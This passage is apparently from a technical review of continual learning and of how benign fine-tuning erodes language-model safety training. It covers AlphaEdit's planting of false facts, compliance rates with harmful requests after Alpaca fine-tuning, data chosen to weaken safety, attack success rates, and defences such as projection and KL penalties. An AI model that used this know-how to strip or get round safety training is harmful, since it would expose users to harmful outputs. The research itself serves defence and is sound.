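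The stored gradients also go out of date as the weights change, and the method can't recompute them because it assumes that the old data are no longer available. In the two-weight network, a gradient stored at (1, 1) allows movement only along the straight line in the direction (1, −1), which leaves the hyperbola of constant output. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, proved that the method avoids forgetting in an idealised regime of very wide networks, where these gradients stay constant during training. They also stress that changes in the gradients matter in practice.

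### Editing facts in a null space

Sometimes the aim is only to correct individual facts in a language model. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, treat the last matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a memory. Its input, called a key, encodes a subject and a relation, such as the Olympics and their location. Its output, called a value, encodes the answer. Their method protects existing facts as follows:

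1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, discard those with eigenvalues above 0.01, and let P be the projection onto the rest.
3. For new facts with keys K₁ and desired values V₁, find the Δ that minimises ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖², where K_p contains the keys of earlier edits.
4. Add ΔP to W.

If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero and so

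(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

This holds for a change of any size, not just to first order, because the layer's output is linear in W. The method therefore computes P only once. But it allows fewer changes, because it fixes the output of a single layer rather than of the whole network. In f(x) = abx, protecting the first layer's output would forbid any change to a, including a rescaling that the inverse rescaling of b would cancel.

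Fang and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make 2,000 edits to the 8-billion-weight version of LLaMA3, replacing true facts with false ones. The edited model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edits, and for 94.2% when the prompt was reworded. With MEMIT, a standard method without the projection, the figures were 65.7% and 64.7%. On prompts about related subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the score fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. The guarantee does not rule out AlphaEdit's loss, because it covers only the sampled keys and treats eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero.

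Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these results, except for one measure of the generated text. When they continued to 10,000 edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and declined after about 5,000. Making many edits also harmed the model's general ability and its refusal of unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's benefit varied among newer models, some of which organise their layers differently from the models it was designed for.

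### Training towards a joint solution

In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020) used low-loss lines to look for networks that had not forgotten earlier tasks. They trained a network on task 1, giving ŵ₁, and then continued training two copies of it. They trained one copy only on task 2, giving ŵ₂, and the other on both tasks together, giving the joint solution w*.

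The loss on task 1 stayed low along the straight line from ŵ₁ to w* but rose along the line from ŵ₁ to ŵ₂. The loss on task 2 was also low along the line from ŵ₂ to w*. After five tasks, the network trained on one task at a time had forgotten task 1 even though it was closer to ŵ₁ than the joint solution was, so distance from ŵ₁ did not explain the difference in loss.

Their method, MC-SGD, looks for such a joint solution without the full old dataset. It first trains on the new task in the ordinary way, then looks for the weights w that minimise the average over α between 0 and 1 of

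L₁(ŵ₁ + α(w − ŵ₁)) + L₂(ŵ₂ + α(w − ŵ₂))

Five values of α are enough in practice, and a few stored examples stand in for the task 1 data. For later tasks, the previous joint solution replaces ŵ₁. The table gives average accuracy after 20 tasks. The MNIST tasks used a small fully connected network, and the CIFAR-100 tasks used a narrow ResNet-18.

| Method | Shuffled MNIST | Rotated MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
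|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| EWC | 70.7% | 48.5% | 42.7% |
| Mixing in stored examples | 72.4% | 69.2% | 46.9% |
| MC-SGD | 85.3% | 82.3% | 63.3% |
| Joint training | 89.5% | 89.8% | 68.8% |

MC-SGD and the version that mixed in old examples both stored one example per class and task, so training along lines made much better use of them. This result depends on the tasks having something in common. When Mirzadeh and colleagues removed the structure shared by two tasks, they found no joint solution connected to ŵ₁ by a low-loss line.

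One of their measurements shows how protecting a fixed set of directions can fail. After five epochs per task, the move from ŵ₁ to ŵ₂ lay largely within the 50 most sharply curved directions of the task 1 loss. After 20 epochs, it lay outside them, but the network still forgot task 1. The loss was flat along the move's direction at ŵ₁ and must have become steeper farther along.

### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training

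Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can undo much of this training even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, and their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small low-rank addition to the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves.

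| Model and fine-tuning | Complied with harmful requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% |

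Llama also lost much of its general knowledge during full fine-tuning, so its drop in safety may partly reflect harsh training settings. Qwen lost far less knowledge but still became much less safe.

Choosing examples whose gradients initially point away from harm offered limited protection. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data, it complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a second selection method, it complied with 66.7%.

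The models could still recognise harmful requests. Ten example refusals were enough to reduce compliance to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

### A fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a geometric explanation. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting model θ*, and H the Hessian of that loss. Let F be the Fisher matrix for safe answers, and P the projection onto its d leading eigenvectors, the sensitive directions. Their Alignment Instability Condition, in which "alignment" refers to safety training and not to the matching of units, has three parts:

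1. Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. The d leading eigenvalues of F are at least λ, and the others add up to at most a small number ε.
2. The first update avoids these directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. Curvature bends the path towards them: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, for some positive γ.

Let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. With very small steps, the weights move at velocity −g. As they move, the gradient changes, which gives the path an acceleration of Hg at the start. After time t,

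θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The second does, so the drift in those directions grows as t². If θ* is the safest possible model, damage grows as the square of the drift, because the first-order term is zero. Ignoring ε and higher-order terms, the damage is therefore at least

½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8

The paper's main text states the law with an extra factor of λ. This counts the sensitivity twice, because γ already includes it. The proof in the appendix omits the extra factor.

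An example with two weights shows the bending. Suppose fine-tuning minimises

L = −x − cxy

from the point (0, 0), and the damage to safety is (λ/2)y². The gradient at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x. Once x is positive, however, raising y also lowers the loss. The weights follow

x′ = 1 + cy, y′ = cx

For small t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2, so the damage is about λc²t⁴/8. With c = 0.1 and λ = 100, the damage is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2, sixteen times as much.

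### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated the harmfulness of the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. Before fine-tuning, the scores were 1.24 for Qwen and 1.11 for LLaMA.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, full | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
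| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

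The paper describes the damage as unavoidable, but two of the LLaMA scores with LoRA were no higher than before fine-tuning.

To check the first condition, Springer and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and found that its eigenvalues fell off steeply. The steep decline among the nonzero eigenvalues is evidence for the condition, but the matrix's low rank alone is not, because a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

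They also computed an overlap score, δᵀFδ, from the total change δ in the weights. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for the harmful datasets than for the harmless ones, but it did not clearly identify the Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety. With LoRA, the score was not clearly related to harmfulness. High overlap at the end of training could also come from an update that pointed in sensitive directions from the start.

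The experiments therefore did not test the new part of the theory. Springer and colleagues did not measure γ or check whether damage grows as t⁴, and they say the necessary curvature calculation requires too much computation to be practical. However, checking the third condition requires only the product of the Hessian with g, and Granziol and Juarev computed such products for models with up to 100 billion weights.

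### Where the law applies

The derivation assumes that no small change would make the starting model safer. Real models don't meet this assumption exactly. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, complied with 6.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. In the example above, suppose the safest value of y is 0.1 instead of 0. Fine-tuning then makes the model safer at first, returns it to its original level of safety at about t = 2, and makes it less safe than it started only after that. An appendix relaxes the assumption but still rules out first-order improvements in safety.

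The law also describes only the early part of fine-tuning, before higher-order terms become important. Even then, a small initial overlap can matter more than the bending. Adding −0.05y to the example's loss gives a drift of about 0.05t + 0.05t², so the direct term, 0.05t, is larger until t = 1.

Springer and colleagues cite the rapid loss of refusals, within five steps in one earlier study, as evidence for their account. But if damage grew as t⁴ throughout a 100-step run, only 1/160,000 of it would have occurred by step five. Direct overlap, or a sharp threshold in behaviour, would explain such a fast collapse at least as well as their account does.

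### Projecting every update

The paper concludes that projection gives only temporary protection unless it tracks the changing sensitive directions. The theorem on bending doesn't establish this, because it assumes ordinary gradient descent and its second condition concerns only the first update. If a method removes the component along the sensitive directions from every update, the weights never move in those directions, however strongly the fine-tuning loss curves.

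In the example, such a projection keeps y at zero, which prevents all damage. It slows learning only slightly, with a fine-tuning loss of −2.00 at t = 2, compared with −2.05 without the projection.

Fixed projection can fail for another reason, which is that the sensitive directions themselves may turn. To include this effect, let the damage be

(λ/2)(y − kx²/2)²

The harmless weights now lie on a parabola instead of a straight line. At (0, 0) the sensitive direction is still y, so all three conditions hold. The table gives the damage at t = 2, again with c = 0.1 and λ = 100. The last column assumes very small steps.

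| Harmless weights | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fixed projection | Recomputed projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, k = 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bend with the path, k = 0.1 | 0.0002 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Bend the other way, k = −0.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 0 |

A fixed projection keeps the network on the line y = 0, but the harmless weights curve away from that line, so the damage grows as t⁴ even though the path no longer bends. Recomputing the direction, as an FIP does, solves the problem in all three cases.

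When k = 0.1, ordinary fine-tuning happens to follow the parabola almost exactly, and its damage grows as t⁸ instead of t⁴, so the three conditions alone do not guarantee the law. The proof has a gap because it treats an error term of order t³ as negligible, although for small t this term is larger than the t⁴ term. An appendix on turning directions also requires γ to exceed a constant that reflects how fast the directions turn. The paper says that turning makes only minor corrections, but this is true only if the directions turn slowly compared with the bending of the path.

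In a later abstract, from June 2026, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, including Springer, were more cautious. They described the conditions as sufficient for cases where fixed protection "can fail".

### Fixed protection in language models

Some projections avoid the problem of turning directions in principle. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a projection Π once, from the inputs that reach a feed-forward layer on harmful prompts, and replaces every update ΔW with ΔWΠ. If Π removes all the directions those inputs use and the inputs don't change, the layer's response to them stays the same however far W moves, as in AlphaEdit. Keeping the inputs the same requires similar protection for every earlier layer that changes. In practice, eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so a method has to choose which directions to leave unprotected. It also can't guarantee anything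 about harmful prompts that use directions absent from its sample.

Even imperfect fixed protection can help considerably. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, describe a method called WSR-Tune. For each layer, it collects the inputs on harmful prompts paired with refusals, and finds the matrix U of eigenvectors of their covariance. It writes the layer's weights in the new coordinates

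W̃ = WU

and freezes the 10% of entries to which the safety loss is most sensitive. Fine-tuning changes only the other entries. Both U and the frozen set stay the same throughout.

The next table gives the average success rate of four kinds of attack on a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B.

| Protection | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8% |
| 10% of ordinary weights frozen | 34.0% |
| 50% of ordinary weights frozen | 18.4% |
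| 10% of entries frozen in the new coordinates | 14.7% |

Changing coordinates lets the method protect combinations of weights instead of single weights, without altering the network. The remaining attacks may succeed because the directions turned, because the method left some sensitive entries free, or because the network had weaknesses before fine-tuning.

Guo and colleagues found direct evidence that sensitivity changes during fine-tuning. After 100 harmless examples, the largest Fisher eigenvalue for refusals in one matrix of the last layer had risen by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 for science questions. They attribute the lost refusals to this increase, but the increase may partly be a consequence of the loss. Their Fisher matrix uses refusals as the correct answers, and its gradients tend to grow when the model gives those answers a lower probability. The increase also does not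 show how far the sensitive directions turned, because an eigenvalue measures only the strength of the sensitivity.

### Other explanations

Later papers mostly propose different mechanisms instead of testing the t⁴ law. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to later fine-tuning pulling the model back along a persistent direction left by early training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a rebound effect that is stronger when the fine-tuning data are less varied, and a driving force that depends on how closely the new data resemble safe or unsafe answers.

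*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during training on 5,000 harmless examples. The weights drifted steadily in a direction associated with unsafe behaviour, while a safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. All these accounts predict some cumulative drift, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. Testing the account of Springer and colleagues would require checking whether the drift starts near zero and grows as t².

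*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* questions whether safety occupies directions of its own. The first condition can hold even if it doesn't, because it requires only that a few directions matter a great deal to safety, and those directions may also matter to other abilities. But if they do, any projection that protects safety would also block useful learning.

Another approach limits the change in outputs directly, without choosing any directions. *Selective Generalization* reports that a simple penalty on the KL divergence, applied to examples of the behaviour to be preserved, worked better than more sophisticated methods. Mixing such examples into the training data was not enough on its own. In the two-weight example, adding the damage to the fine-tuning loss keeps the damage below 0.001 at t = 2 for all three values of k. The penalty works there because it measures drift from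 the original model at every step and counteracts it as soon as it appears. This approach requires examples of the behaviour to be preserved, and *Selective Generalization* still found a consistent trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the old behaviour.
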